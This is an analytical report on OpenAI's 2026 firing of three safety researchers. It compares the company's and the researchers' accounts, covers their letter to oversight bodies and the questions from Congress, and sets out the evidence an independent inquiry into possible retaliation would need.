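OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It also told reporters that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, but gave no examples.

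The researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company and deny being the source for The Information. They say its article damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. The table gives the reasons they say they heard, drawn from their public statements and letter. The last column lists records that could help settle each dispute.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | Useful records |
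|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no examples and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood | His instructions for the METR work; notes from the dismissal meeting |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply a leak | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The documents he shared; his messages to managers |
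| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The IT department's request log; the executive's account |

### Where the two accounts conflict

OpenAI and Korbak disagree about why he was dismissed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR when it spoke to Fortune. But *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was at least part of the problem. Korbak says the work was the only reason he heard.

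OpenAI says the rules were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing its policies for the METR investigation as the work went on. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a strict general rule on secrets but managers routinely allowed exceptions. The researchers may also have broken a rule while sincerely believing they had permission. They word their denial as a belief, writing that "at no point do we believe" they exceeded the mandates of their jobs.

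Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Hundreds of its employees signed the petition on pacing, and there is no sign that it dismissed people simply for signing. The researchers themselves say that senior people supported Balesni's work. But a company could frighten its critics by dismissing only a few of them, and these three were unusually prominent.

OpenAI has not said which policies the three researchers broke, what information was involved or who decided to dismiss them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers have heard rumours that they shared a memo meant for the board, but they say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it.

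### The letter to three oversight bodies

A week after the dismissals, the researchers published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council. They chose these bodies because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

The SSC is made up of directors, and the SAG is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. Much less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. Its name suggests that it advises on whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission, and the researchers evidently thought it had some responsibility for safety. It is unclear who its members are, what powers it has, or whether it can investigate anything, so an employee would have trouble deciding whether to write to it.

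The researchers warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals, so the three bodies could accept every recommendation without finding out whether OpenAI had treated the researchers fairly.

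None of the three bodies is known to have replied publicly or opened an inquiry, though they may have acted in private. OpenAI itself said it agreed with the recommendations, and gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo went out the day before the researchers published their letter, so the company evidently already knew what they were recommending.

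All three bodies would have had difficulty investigating. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety, who may well belong to the SAG, told him the company no longer trusted him. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, and if any of them sit on the SSC, the committee would include possible witnesses. Paul Christiano is probably the SSC member best able to judge whether a technical detail was sensitive, but METR grew out of a research centre that he founded, so OpenAI's managers might doubt his neutrality. It is also unclear whether the SSC's powers over safety and security extend to dismissals, though it could at least ask whether losing these three people had weakened the company's safety work.

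### Questions from Congress and the new auditors

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

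These are the right questions, though the lawmakers were not neutral. Greg Casar, who led them, had already written that the company appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Nolan. As members of the minority party, they couldn't compel OpenAI to answer. They set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, but their investigations concern safety practices and incidents. Investigators might still find documents about the dismissals, since two of the researchers worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

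The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it hasn't. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of the others is Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found. The programme has rules for discussions between assessors and employees, and these may meet part of the request for clearer boundaries.

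OpenAI might have done this without the letter, because Altman had promised the access on 12 September. A company can also take a researcher's advice and still have dismissed the researcher unfairly. An employee who cares most about the outcome may find this acceptable, but most employees would probably also want to keep their jobs.

### Why confidentiality rules make retaliation hard to prove or disprove

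Researchers can hardly describe a danger in a model without using confidential information, because test results, transcripts and training methods are usually secret. A single message to an outsider can therefore be both a warning and a breach of company policy. If OpenAI dismissed an employee over such a message, it could truthfully cite the breach, and the employee could just as truthfully say the dismissal was for discussing safety.

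People also break these rules by accident, and a large company probably overlooks many small breaches. If it searches the phones of its most outspoken researchers, it will quite likely find a breach. But an honest investigation into a leak about monitoring might also start with those researchers, because they knew the facts and often talked to outsiders.

Disappearing messages are similarly ambiguous. Somebody leaking secrets would use them, but so would a careful researcher who didn't want sensitive conversations stored on a phone. Even Sutskever, a director, sent his memo about Altman that way. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the employee can use them to show whether there was a breach.

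Neither side can easily publish its evidence, because OpenAI might have to reveal the design it was trying to protect and the researchers might have to break their duty of confidentiality. OpenAI would have the same reasons for silence whether its evidence was strong or weak, so outsiders can't infer much from its not giving details. It could still have given the three researchers a written list of the alleged breaches, since they already knew the information, but Korbak says he received nothing in writing.

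Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, says that California protects people who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private groups, and he thinks it probably shouldn't. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Balesni says he spoke both to outside groups and to OpenAI's directors and executives, so whether the law protects him could depend on which of these conversations led to his dismissal.

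### What an independent inquiry would need

An investigator could find out a lot without publishing any secrets. The most useful evidence would be:

- the information rules in force on each date, with any instructions to staff who worked with METR;
- the full list of alleged breaches, including any that nobody put to the researchers;
- messages between the people who decided on the dismissals, from before the leak as well as after it;
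- records of how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules;
- accounts from METR and Greenblatt of what they received.

Comparing the researchers' treatment with that of other employees would probably reveal the most. If ten people had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and OpenAI had dismissed only the three who campaigned for monitorable models, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. If it had also dismissed an engineer with no interest in safety for the same conduct, its account would be much more credible. The earlier messages matter because if executives had already discussed removing the researchers in August, they could hardly blame an article from September.

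The researchers would need to be released from their confidentiality duties to answer fully. The people who received the information would also have to cooperate. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked, and it has reason to be cautious because it depends on OpenAI for access to the company's models. An investigator should be able to promise that nothing a witness says will affect that access.

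An inquiry into the researchers' dismissals would need an investigator chosen by someone other than the executives who approved them, which makes the WilmerHale review a poor model. It would need to publish a direct answer on whether the researchers' safety work contributed to their dismissal, even if it kept the technical details secret. It would also need the power to recommend compensation or reinstatement, because otherwise the researchers would have little reason to take part.

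### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October. It is unclear whether either of them first took his complaint through a formal internal channel, or what came of it if he did, so their resignations don't show that those channels failed. A channel at Anthropic might not have helped Coxon much anyway. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, and nobody at Anthropic could have fixed OpenAI's testing.

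### The concerns nobody hears about

These cases are not a fair sample of what happens to employees who raise concerns, because when a manager promptly fixes a problem that an employee reports, neither has any reason to tell the press. If a company received 100 serious concerns in a year, dealt properly with 95 and dismissed one of the people who raised the other five, the public would probably hear only about the dismissal. The news coverage might look the same for a company that ignored 95 of its 100 concerns and also dismissed one person.

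Even when employees get their way, the public may learn of it only through a leak. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute that staff won against Greg Brockman, which outsiders would not otherwise have known about.

Bad outcomes can stay hidden too. An employee who loses a promotion after criticising a launch may never be sure why, and would struggle to interest a reporter. Others may say nothing because they signed a settlement or worry about their next job. OpenAI's exit agreements kept some former employees quiet until 2024, and nobody knows how many of them had something to report. So the public cases could make the companies look worse or better than they are.

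A company could look for signs of retaliation by checking whether employees who raised safety concerns under their own names were less likely than colleagues in similar jobs to still work there a year later. Some of those who raised concerns would have left anyway because they disagreed with the company. Still, a large difference between the two groups would give the board a good reason to investigate, even if no single case proved retaliation.
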